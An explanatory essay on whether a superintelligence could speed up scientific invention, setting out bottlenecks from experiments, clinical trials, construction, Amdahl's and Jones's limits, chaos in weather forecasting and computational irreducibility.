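Models do worse when nobody can state in advance what a right answer looks like. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November, the research group Epoch AI graded six recent models by hand on tasks from its own work. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model behind the spanning-tree algorithm, averaged 65 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key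 findings.

They also preferred their own output to better human work. This may be the most damaging result for the prospect of fast discovery, because a system gains little from producing many answers if it cannot recognise the better ones. However, the tasks all came from one organisation, and two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

*TASTE* (August 2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested judgement more directly. For each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, models had to pick the one that experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people and 50 per cent by chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

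With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by five points, so the test cannot show that newer models have got worse. It does suggest that their judgement has not improved as fast as their mathematics. Anthropic's own test is evidence against this, since Claude usually chose better next steps than human researchers did. But choosing the next step in a project already under way is a narrower decision than choosing which project to start.

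### More results than people can read

A checked proof can still be very hard to learn from. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that nobody yet fully understands the Riemann proof. The Yang–Mills committee said that it did not yet fully understand the model's 1,147-page written argument either. The Clay Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians before it considers awarding a prize. People can use the theorem in the meantime, but extracting ideas that they can apply elsewhere could take just as long.

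A Lean check does not guarantee that the accompanying paper is right either. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did not match the written version. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians who read the paper to learn how the proof works may therefore be studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

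The volume of work makes careful reading even harder. OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. That month, arXiv, where researchers in mathematics, physics and computing post papers before formal review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

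Times Higher Education reported that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, or about 1,360 a day. Lean can help with only a small share of these papers, because most report measurements, simulations or arguments that nobody has translated into code. AI systems could read them all within hours, but they would often misjudge which ones matter if the TASTE results hold more widely.

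## Discovery that needs experiments, trials and construction

Unlike a proof, a vaccine needs months of tests on thousands of people. In January 2020, the biotechnology company Moderna and the American National Institutes of Health settled on the design of a Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine 340 days later. Designing it instantly would have saved only two of those 342 days.

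The third premise, that only thought and computation limit the pace of invention, is therefore false as a general rule. But planning, manufacturing and paperwork took up many of those 340 days, and critics and advocates of the singularity disagree about how much of such a delay a superintelligence could remove.

### Thinkism and the replies to it

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, calls the premise "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, he quotes a scenario in which a newly superhuman AI takes only hours to work out how proteins fold, then emails orders to laboratories that make them. Two days later, it has proteins that assemble themselves into a nanomachine. Kelly expects that not much would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

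His main reason is that experiments take calendar time. Thinking faster doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer can simulate a cell quickly, but researchers still have to test the simulation against real cells, which are slow. Part of the scenario has since come true, as AI can now predict the shapes of proteins within minutes. Nobody has yet built a self-assembling nanomachine, but no superintelligence has tried to build one.

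Yudkowsky holds nearly the opposite view. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, aliens send humanity a picture by making stars flicker, one bit a second for about a month and a half. The next picture comes ten years later, and by the third, human physicists have worked out much of the physics of the aliens' universe. For the aliens, who live far more slowly, almost no time has passed. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

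Information theory allows for something like this. An ideal yes-or-no answer halves the remaining possibilities, so 20 of them can pick out one theory from a million. The first picture in the story contains about 4.2 million bits. If every bit gave the observer new and relevant information, a single picture would be more than enough.

Most of the bits in a video of an apple are redundant, and few have anything to do with gravity. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal gives the example of two 100-gram apples half a metre apart. In ten seconds, their gravity would pull each apple about a billionth of a metre towards the other, while a light breeze would push on them billions of times harder. A webcam cannot record that movement. The video even counts slightly against Newton's theory, since it shows two objects falling side by side with no visible attraction. To measure the attraction,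 Henry Cavendish had to build a shielded apparatus with huge lead balls.

titotal has the better of this exchange, at least as far as the apple is concerned. Cleverness reduces how much evidence a thinker needs, but it cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. titotal also grants that an AI with the same experimental results as human physicists would have reached their theories much faster. A real superintelligence would start with the whole scientific literature, which contains far more than three frames of video.

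Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more moderate case in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that minds a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. But they expect fast thinkers to notice that experiments are holding them up and to work on reducing the delay. Such thinkers could look for the answer in old data, find a quicker test, or run many rough tests at once. They could also skip the test by building a device that would work whichever of their ten best guesses was right.

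Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year plan, or only about 15 per cent faster. Later progress supports their argument better. Within two decades, laboratories had cut the time to sequence a human genome from 13 years to less than a day. This made the slow step several thousand times faster, but people needed years to build and test the new machines.

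Yudkowsky and Soares also cite general relativity, which astronomers tested during the solar eclipse of 1919. They argue that careful thinkers did not need to wait for the eclipse, because the theory already explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. Existing data can support a theory in this way when the theory predicts an exact number that someone has already measured. No theory of the human body is that precise, so old data can seldom settle whether a new drug is safe.

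### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between these two. He imagines millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel prizewinner, and asks how much that intelligence would help with a given task and how soon. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. A field that has run out of data may gain little from more intelligence, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots.

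Besides data, he lists the speed of the outside world, the unpredictability of some systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Most of these limits are strictest at first, but over time intelligence can get around some of them, for example by finding a test on cells to replace one on animals.

Amodei guesses that such AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He reasons that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in the field. Small groups make most of these discoveries, often long after they became possible. Scientists knew about CRISPR, a defence bacteria use against viruses, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

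This is good evidence against Kelly's claim that reading the literature cannot yield much. But after the discovery of the editing tool in 2012, developers still needed 11 years to get the first CRISPR treatment approved. If someone had seen the possibility at once, the whole path would have taken 11 years instead of 36, a little over three times faster.

Amodei, who heads a leading AI company and has reason to be optimistic about its product, is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because experiments and new equipment need a certain number of rounds, each with a delay, and too much would have to go right the first time. He also says it is false that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days. He therefore defends the modest reading of "instantaneous" but rejects the practical one.

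### Amdahl's law

Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is a case of a rule that computer engineers have long used. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued against relying on large numbers of processors, because they cannot share out the parts of a program that have to run in sequence. Later writers turned the argument into a formula. If a fraction f of the total time goes S times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

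1/(1 − f + f/S)

However large S becomes, this factor cannot exceed 1/(1 − f).

Take a ten-year research programme that includes one year nobody can shorten, such as a year of watching patients. Here f is 0.9.

| Speed-up of the other nine years | Length of the programme | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.5 years | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 1.9 years | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 13 months | 9.2 times |
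| infinite | 1 year | 10 times |

Infinite intelligence therefore gives at most a tenfold speed-up. It finishes only about a month sooner than intelligence that does the other nine years of work a hundred times faster.

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) did a similar calculation for a three-year biomedical project. They assumed 24 months of thinking, analysis and writing, and 12 months of laboratory work, including 3 months of biological processes that cannot be sped up. If AI makes the thinking, analysis and writing 100 times faster but the laboratory work takes as long as before, the project still takes about a year. If robots also make the other nine months of laboratory work 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, including the 3 months of biological processes.

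That is again a tenfold speed-up, and making everything else infinitely fast would raise it only to twelvefold. Hebenstreit and colleagues took their speed-up factors from the best results for particular tasks, and most of the eight senior researchers they consulted thought these were too high for designing and running experiments. The biologists may be too pessimistic about AI, as mathematicians have recently been, but some of their reasons don't depend on how good AI gets. One needed to see the effect of a treatment after three months, and another needed blood from 200 people.

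Fields differ widely in how much of their work AI could speed up. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that the share is 90 per cent in pure mathematics but only 30 per cent in commercial aviation, where companies must build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, satisfy regulators and replace whole fleets. On those figures, AI that did its share of the work instantly would make progress ten times as fast in mathematics and about 1.4 times as fast in aviation.

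A tenfold speedup already looks too low for some mathematical work, since Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into code about 165 times faster than planned. Such estimates can be too low because Amdahl's law applies to a fixed list of steps, and a better method can remove a step that everyone thought necessary.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) presents Amdahl's law alongside the computer scientist John Gustafson's counterpoint that extra capacity can go into doing more jobs at once, even if no single job gets faster. Suppose a superintelligence starts three new research programmes every day, and each takes a year to produce an invention. After the first year, three inventions arrive every day, but someone who wants a particular invention that is not yet under way still has to wait a year. The time between inventions can therefore become very short, but the practical reading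 remains false because it concerns the wait.

### Jones's limit on progress per dollar

Research budgets matter as well as research time. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, whose equation describes ideas getting harder to find) treats research as a large set of tasks, some done by machines and some by people. He asks how much progress each dollar buys when a laboratory divides its money between machines and people in the best way.

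Let γ be the share of tasks that AI does. Let c_AI be the cost of a unit of work on those tasks, and c_H the cost of a unit of work by people on the rest. A number θ, which is negative here, describes how well a good performance on one task can make up for a poor one on another. The lower θ is, the worse the bottlenecks. Jones's growth equation then comes to

growth rate = G / [γ(c_AI)^b + (1 − γ)(c_H)^b]^(1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

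G is the research budget multiplied by factors that AI does not change in the short run.

The ceiling follows in three steps.

1. Start with AI that costs as much as people for the same work, so c_AI = c_H. The shares γ and 1 − γ add up to 1, and the growth rate is G/c_H.
2. Now make AI infinitely good at its tasks, so that c_AI falls to zero. Because θ is negative, b lies between 0 and 1, and the whole AI term vanishes. The growth rate becomes G/[(1 − γ)^(1/b) c_H].
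3. Divide the second growth rate by the first. The budget and c_H cancel, which leaves (1 − γ)^(−1/b), or

(1 − γ)^(1/θ − 1)

With θ = −1, the ceiling is 4 if AI does half the tasks and 100 if it does nine-tenths. The table compares this ceiling with the one from Amdahl's law, taking γ as the share of time that AI removes.

| Share γ | Amdahl's law (time) | Jones, θ = −1 (progress per dollar) | Jones, θ = −½ (progress per dollar) |
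|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 2 | 3 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Jones's ceilings are higher because a laboratory can move money, but not time, from one task to another. When AI does half of the tasks at no cost, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the other half, so each of those tasks gets twice as much. That doubles progress, and having only half as many tasks to pay for doubles it again. But doubling the budget of a two-year survival study does not let it finish in one year. A hundredfold rise in progress per dollar might therefore mean a hundred times as many drugs from the same budget, with each taking as long as before.

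The value of θ matters a great deal. Jones uses −1, based on an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor that estimated θ for hundreds of fields of science and technology. The estimates were below zero in every field and about −1 in the typical one. The study compared teams of people with different abilities, so it may be a poor guide to what happens when one input becomes millions of times better. History suggests that bottlenecks are strong in that case too. A computer does in a minute a statistical calculation that would take Jones a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up by nearly as much.

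Jones also calculates the gains starting from roughly today's conditions, with equipment and materials accounting for a third of research spending. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, progress would speed up only 2.25 times. If AI also did a quarter of the work people now do, the speed-up could reach 4 times, and if it did nine-tenths, 225 times. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over about half of people's research tasks, however well it does the tasks it already has.

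These figures each cover one field. Health and living standards depend on many fields, and Jones expects the slow ones to hold back overall progress. The figures also describe only the initial effect of better AI. Later gains are smaller if discoveries get harder as a field advances.

### Proteins and crystals

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best example of AI replacing an experiment. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Measuring a single shape in the laboratory could take a doctoral student several years, and AlphaFold's public database holds more than 200 million predictions. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has described this as doing a billion years of doctoral work in one year.

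AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured and deposited in a shared archive since 1971. Duraisamy estimates that measuring them took perhaps 100,000 years of doctoral work. If both estimates are roughly right, AI multiplied the value of that work ten thousandfold, but researchers had to do the work first. Few fields have half a century of consistent measurements for an AI system to learn from. Jones adds that AlphaFold, despite its success, has not made drug design as a whole much faster, because finding a protein's shape is only one of many steps.

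In materials science, AI has predicted far more materials than people could test. DeepMind's GNoME, which Quantum Zeitgeist cites as the first step of its loop, predicted 2.2 million crystals and picked out about 380,000 as the most stable. When DeepMind announced the crystals in 2023, other laboratories had already made 736 of them. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known crystals, and some contained scarce radioactive elements, which manufacturers would avoid.

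The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tried to close the gap with robots. It mixed powders, heated them, analysed the products with X-rays and chose the next recipe itself. Its team reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman and colleagues reviewed the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought that in about two-thirds of the successful cases, the robots had made a known compound in which atoms of different elements share the same positions at random, and the software had mistaken it for a new, ordered one.

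The A-Lab's team replied that the project was meant to show that a laboratory could run by itself, and that it had done so. The dispute suggests that once robots make samples quickly, identifying what they made can become the bottleneck. Better software could fix that mistake in identification without new experiments, so it counts less against fast discovery than the years of testing a new battery material needs.

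### Drugs, mammograms and software

Rentosertib is one of the furthest along in development of the drugs that AI helped discover. It is intended to treat a disease that scars the lungs, and Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. The company had a candidate ready for safety studies in 18 months. Hebenstreit and colleagues put the usual time at five or six years, so this was more than three times as fast.

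The human trials have moved at a more ordinary pace. Insilico chose its candidate in early 2021 and published the results of a mid-stage trial in June 2025. The trial gave 71 patients in China one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. On the highest dose, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres, while it fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. That is promising for a disease in which breathing usually worsens steadily. But each group had fewer than 20 patients, so the results justify a larger trial but don't establish that the drug works.

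Suppose a typical drug takes six years to reach clinical trials and seven more to get through trials and approval. Cutting the first six years to 18 months would shorten the total from 13 years to 8.5, a speed-up of about 1.5 times. Eliminating them entirely would shorten it to seven years, a speed-up of about 1.9 times.

Trials can take just as long when the invention is software. In Sweden, about 106,000 women took part in a randomised trial of AI that helps radiologists read mammograms. Gommers and colleagues published the main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for the usual two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had already shown that AI cut the reading workload by 44 per cent.

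The software assesses an image in moments, but the trial took almost five years. Recruitment ran from April 2021 to December 2022, and the researchers then waited two years to see which women developed cancer between screenings. Such cancers were 12 per cent less common with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. A company that released a new version every year would have released several more before it learned how well the first one worked.

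Even a product made entirely on computers can have slow steps. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. If the other steps took as long as before, Amdahl's law implies that coding made up about 36 per cent of the work behind a release. Infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56 per cent. These figures are rough because 180 per cent is the highest of the estimates. AI may also take over more of the reviewing, testing and planning that now limit releases.

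### Robots, simulations and quicker trials

Robot laboratories speed up research mainly by working at night and handling many samples at once. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as many as a person would have managed. The system handled 16 samples in parallel, so if it was always full, each experiment took about four and a half hours, roughly the half-day of work it would take by hand. The gain is large when the experiments are independent but disappears when each depends on the result of the last.

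Shared facilities could make such laboratories easier to use. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes experiments as services that an AI system can order much as a program requests data. But delays outside the laboratory can offset much of the time saved. One protein-engineering project took six months, partly because of shipping, and its researchers thought continuous operation could cut this to one or two weeks.

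Better predictions also affect whether it makes sense to test designs one at a time or many at once. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models an inventor who ranks possible designs by their chance of success and then pays to test them. Suppose each test takes a month and each design has a 5 per cent chance of working. Testing one design at a time takes 20 months on average. Testing 100 at once takes one month and almost certainly finds one that works, but costs five times as much. If AI raises the chance of success to 50 per cent, testing one at a time takes two months on average and costs a tenth as much as it did at 5 per cent. However good the predictions are, the inventor must still wait at least a month unless they trust them enough to skip the test.

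Engineers skip tests when they know their parts well. An experienced designer can send a circuit board to the factory and expect it to work the first time. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that a designer could not expect the same of nanomachines, because nobody has yet studied their components in isolation. Simulation could supply some of the missing knowledge, and quantum computers might one day make simulations of certain molecules more accurate. But simulation replaces the most experiments where researchers have already checked its results against reality many times, as they have for aircraft wings and chips.

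Clinical trials are slow for several reasons, which need different remedies. Moderna's main trial had about 30,000 volunteers and based its final result on 196 cases of Covid-19. With twice as many volunteers, the cases would have come in about twice as fast. More volunteers would not have shortened the Swedish follow-up, because the two years between each woman's screenings would still have had to pass.

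A more effective drug also needs a smaller trial. The number of patients required falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Amodei relies on this when he argues that trials are slow mostly because today's drugs barely work. He thinks regulators could arguably have approved the Covid-19 vaccines after about two months. But American regulators wanted a typical volunteer to have two months of safety checks after the second dose. Moderna gave that dose four weeks after the first, so this rule alone set a minimum of about three months.

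Safety also limits how small a trial can be. A trial has to treat about 30,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that occurs in one person in 10,000. If the side effect appears only after a year, the trial has to last a year.

Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign of benefit instead of waiting for the benefit itself. This can save years, but it can also mislead them. In the late 1980s, doctors were prescribing two drugs that reliably suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, assuming this would prevent deaths. In an American trial, patients on the drugs died more than twice as often as those on a placebo. A superintelligence might choose better early signs, but it would need trials that measured the final outcome to learn which signs predict it.

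Administrative delays are the easiest to remove. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite average waits of 50 to 138 days for ethical approval, and 199 days between a paper's first posting and its publication. AI could check most ethics applications within minutes and search medical records for suitable volunteers. People would still have to decide how far to trust those checks. All eight of the biomedical researchers expected that the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would limit the pace at least moderately.

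### Building the invention

A correct idea can take decades to build. In 1903, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that a rocket burning liquid fuel could go fast enough to reach space. The first rocket got there 41 years later, as Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) recounts. Some of that delay came from a lack of interest and money, and some from engineering that a superintelligence could have done sooner. But engineers also had to make pumps, valves and engines, and learn from the ones that exploded.

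Construction times vary so much that few can be close to a physical limit. Tesla broke ground on its Shanghai car factory in January 2019 and delivered the first cars from it that December, while many comparable factories take two or three years. Robots working around the clock from a flawless plan could presumably build even faster, though concrete would still need time to harden.

The largest gains would come from factories that build more factories. Damon Binder, whose work Epoch AI cites, estimates that a simple solar power system that robots could build and extend could double in size within weeks. If each doubling took three weeks, the system would grow a thousandfold in about seven months. Nobody has built this design, and Binder assumes that robot labour is already abundant. Anything that needed the extra capacity would still have to wait weeks or months.

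Epoch AI thinks forecasters have spent far more effort on how capable AI will become than on how hard particular technologies are to build. It proposes choosing one technology, stating what the AI systems can do and what equipment they control, and working out how long they would need to build it. Binder's work is the only public example it could think of that combines detailed engineering with explicit assumptions about AI.

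## Whether natural systems are too complex to model

The fourth premise is that nothing in nature is too complex for a superintelligence to model or design. Critics often merge two claims, that nobody can model living systems well enough and that nobody can build them, but either can be true without the other. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone had a model of yeast, and astronomers can model a star that no engineer could build. The evidence on building includes attempts to create ecosystems, such as the sealed habitats of Biosphere 2 in Arizona. The evidence on modelling comes mainly from mathematics, weather forecasting and studies of food webs.

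### Ito's case against reduction

Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, argued against the singularity on ecological grounds in *Resisting Reduction* (2017). The essay describes an ecosystem as a trade in many "currencies". Plants turn water, carbon dioxide and sunlight into glucose and oxygen, and other organisms convert those into something else. Unlike money, each molecule is useful only to certain processes. Over billions of years, these exchanges have grown into networks that regulate themselves.

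Ito writes that believers in the singularity think the world is "knowable" and that powerful enough computers could simulate it. He compares this belief to a religion. In his view, problems such as climate change and chronic disease often result from the tools people used on earlier problems, so more resources and greater control will not be enough to solve them.

Much of the essay is about what people should aim for, and a superintelligence could share Ito's preference for flourishing over growth. He also asserts that the real world is unknowable, but does not derive this from the complexity of ecosystems. Self-regulation can make a system easier to predict. A healthy person's temperature will be close to 37 degrees tomorrow, although nobody can track the molecules that keep it there.

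Ito is more persuasive when he points out that the observer is often part of the system. If an app tells every driver that a bridge is clear, the bridge fills up. A forecast about people therefore has to allow for their reactions to it. This is sometimes possible. For example, a forecast of a ten-minute delay could deter just enough drivers that the delay is in fact ten minutes. Weather forecasters do not have this problem because the weather does not react to their forecasts.

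### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith go further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, claiming that complex systems are mathematically impossible to model. They define a complex system, roughly, as one that changes its parts and behaviour over time, depends on its surroundings, behaves chaotically, and never reaches equilibrium because it runs on outside energy. Brains and ecosystems qualify, but a nuclear reactor in normal operation does not. Their argument, slightly shortened, runs as follows.

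1. Human-level AI needs technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.

Conclusion: human-level AI is impossible.

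They then rule out the singularity, which would require an AI that could design a more intelligent one. At first, that AI would have to persuade people to help it. Only a human-level AI could do that, and they have already argued that such an AI cannot exist.

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three kinds of impossibility. Something is technically impossible if today's technology cannot do it, physically impossible if it would break a law of physics, and mathematically impossible if no solution exists, however good the data and computers are. They argue that even a machine with the general intelligence of a crow is impossible, mainly in the mathematical sense. The 2025 second edition of their book keeps the core argument.

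Step 4 matters most for invention. If it is true, even a superintelligence built another way could not model a forest or a human body well enough to predict how either would behave.

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that a claim of mathematical impossibility needs a mathematical proof, which Landgrebe and Smith's book does not contain. They write that complex systems do not meet the conditions for any "known" type of model, which leaves open whether someone could find a new type. Turing's result about programs that never stop has no such gap, because it covers every possible program.

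One of their own examples, the motion of three or more bodies that attract one another by gravity, shows that a mathematical impossibility can have little practical effect. No general formula gives the bodies' paths, but navigators calculate them in small steps. In 2022 NASA steered a spacecraft into an asteroid about 160 metres wide, some 11 million kilometres from Earth.

Rapaport also doubts that AI needs perfect models. A self-driving car only has to cause fewer serious accidents than people do to be worth having. There is also no standard human brain to copy. People's intelligence varies, and an AI only has to fall somewhere within that range. Similarly, a program can generate realistic hurricanes without being able to predict where the next real one will come ashore.

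Landgrebe and Smith reply that they never asked for perfection. They say that nobody understands how a foraging parrot masters a new situation, so nobody knows how to emulate intelligence even roughly. But people do not have accurate models of storms or stock markets either. If people cope anyway, rough models must be enough, and if they do not, a machine could match them without coping either.

Recent developments have weakened step 2 the most. The AI systems of 2026 learned from text and practice, without anyone modelling a brain. Landgrebe and Smith classed language models as narrow AI because, they argued, the models can respond only to prompts about what their training material contains. That claim is hard to reconcile with this year's proofs of conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades.

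These replies do not show that a superintelligence could model everything. Landgrebe and Smith themselves allow for useful models of certain features of infectious diseases, single-gene diseases and the way antibiotics work. So the practical question is which features of a complex system someone can predict, how far ahead and how accurately.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow until two almost identical beginnings lead to quite different outcomes. While the differences are small, they grow exponentially:

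e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/D)

Here e₀ is the error in the first measurement, t is the time since then, and D is the time the error takes to double. If a forecast stays useful until the error reaches some level e_max, the prediction horizon H is

H = D × log₂(e_max/e₀)

The forecast horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so large improvements in measurement extend it little. A thousandfold improvement lets errors double about ten more times before the forecast fails. If errors double every two days, that adds about 20 days of useful forecasts, and a millionfold improvement adds about 40. Extending the horizon by a year would require measurements about 10^55 times more precise.

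A faster computer can finish the forecast sooner and try many possible starting states, but it cannot determine which one is real. Quantum computers and even hypercomputation have the same limit.

The weather may be harder to predict than this formula implies, because errors in the smallest eddies grow fastest and spread to larger ones. Each improvement in measurement would then extend the forecast by less than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added four days, the second two, the third one, and so on, the total gain would never exceed eight days. Solomonoff's shrinking doubling times add up to a finite time for the same reason.

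Estimates of how far ahead weather can be predicted have risen over the decades. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, based on an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. More detailed simulations later suggested a limit of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics.

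Vonich and Hakim then looked for starting conditions that would keep forecasts accurate for longer. They took GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, and adjusted its starting data for 2020 to fit its forecasts to what had happened that year. Across 732 forecasts, this reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent. When they adjusted the starting data for a smaller set of forecasts to fit the following 32 days, those forecasts remained useful, by a common measure, for 27.5 days.

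But this method requires data on the future weather to find the right starting conditions. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 per cent. Much of the adjustment probably compensated for GraphCast's faults. The results suggest that the two-week limit may not be a law of nature, at least for large weather patterns, but nobody has yet found such starting conditions in time to make a real forecast.

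### Good forecasts from incomplete models

The best evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's step 4 is that AI models now forecast the weather, a standard example of a complex system, better by most measures than the physics-based models that preceded them. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its first AI system into operation in February 2025. According to ECMWF (2025), it makes a forecast with about a thousandth of the energy the physics-based system needs. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the centre's AI forecasts typically had errors 5 to 15 per cent lower up to about two weeks ahead. For rain, this gave half a day to a day of extra warning.

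The AI system predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately than the physics-based system but underestimates their strength. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, found that before any statistical correction, the physics-based system's sets of forecasts were clearly better at every range they examined. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* still calls forecasting three or four weeks ahead very challenging. AI has therefore improved forecasts and reduced the computing they need, but it has not extended their range very far.

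Even this much success is surprising, because today's models learn from only about 40 years of records. An earlier estimate was that forecasting the weather from past data alone, by finding days that closely resembled the present one, would take about 10^30 years of records. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the models' accuracy to the fact that their training data leave out some detail.

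They tested this on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow, large-scale variables and 256 fast, small-scale ones. Neural networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them about seven times more accurately than networks given every variable at every step. Similarly, the version of Pangu-Weather that advances 24 hours at a time made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that advances one hour at a time did so for only two.

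Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that a network can learn the average effect of small eddies on large weather systems without calculating each eddy, and so avoid the errors that grow fastest. This is strong evidence that a useful model need not include everything in the system, and for some purposes a more complete model is worse.

But leaving out detail has drawbacks. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent AI models still failed to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. A model without that growth can make the weather look more predictable than it is, which is a reason for caution about the month-long GraphCast forecasts.

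AI forecasts also tend to be too smooth. A common scoring method counts a misplaced storm as two errors, one where it was forecast and one where it occurred, so a model can improve its score by predicting a weaker, blurred storm. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), an ongoing comparison of forecasts from 11 institutions, finds this unphysical smoothing in accurate ten-day AI forecasts. Hybrid models avoid some of this smoothing by using an AI forecast to guide the large-scale flow and a physics-based model to fill in the detail.

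AI weather models have trouble with extremes unlike anything in their training data, which is a more serious weakness for invention. An inventor usually wants to know what will happen when something new enters a system, such as a drug in a body or an altered microbe in a lake, and past records may contain nothing similar.

Better models can at least reduce the number of things that need measuring. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) tested four AI weather models. It supplied perfect data on temperature, wind or pressure partway through a 60-day forecast and checked whether the models used the data to correct their other predictions. Some looked promising as a cheap way to test designs for new weather satellites, but one performed poorly and became unstable in one setting.

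### When a calculation has no shortcut

Even with perfect measurements, a superintelligence would still have to calculate what happens next. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no calculation can reach its outcome with much less work than following it step by step. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he argues that such processes are common in nature and will prevent AI from ever solving science completely.

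His best-known example, rule 30, starts with a row of white cells and one black one. If the cell directly above a new cell, or the one above and to its right, is black, the new cell takes the opposite colour to the one above and to its left. Otherwise, it copies the colour of the one above and to its left. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the first five rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. A regular pattern forms along the left edge, but the middle looks random.

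Wolfram also trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a system of this kind. The network continued the simple parts of the pattern correctly but usually got the details of the complicated parts wrong. A program that ran the rule itself would have made no mistakes, but it would have had to compute every step.

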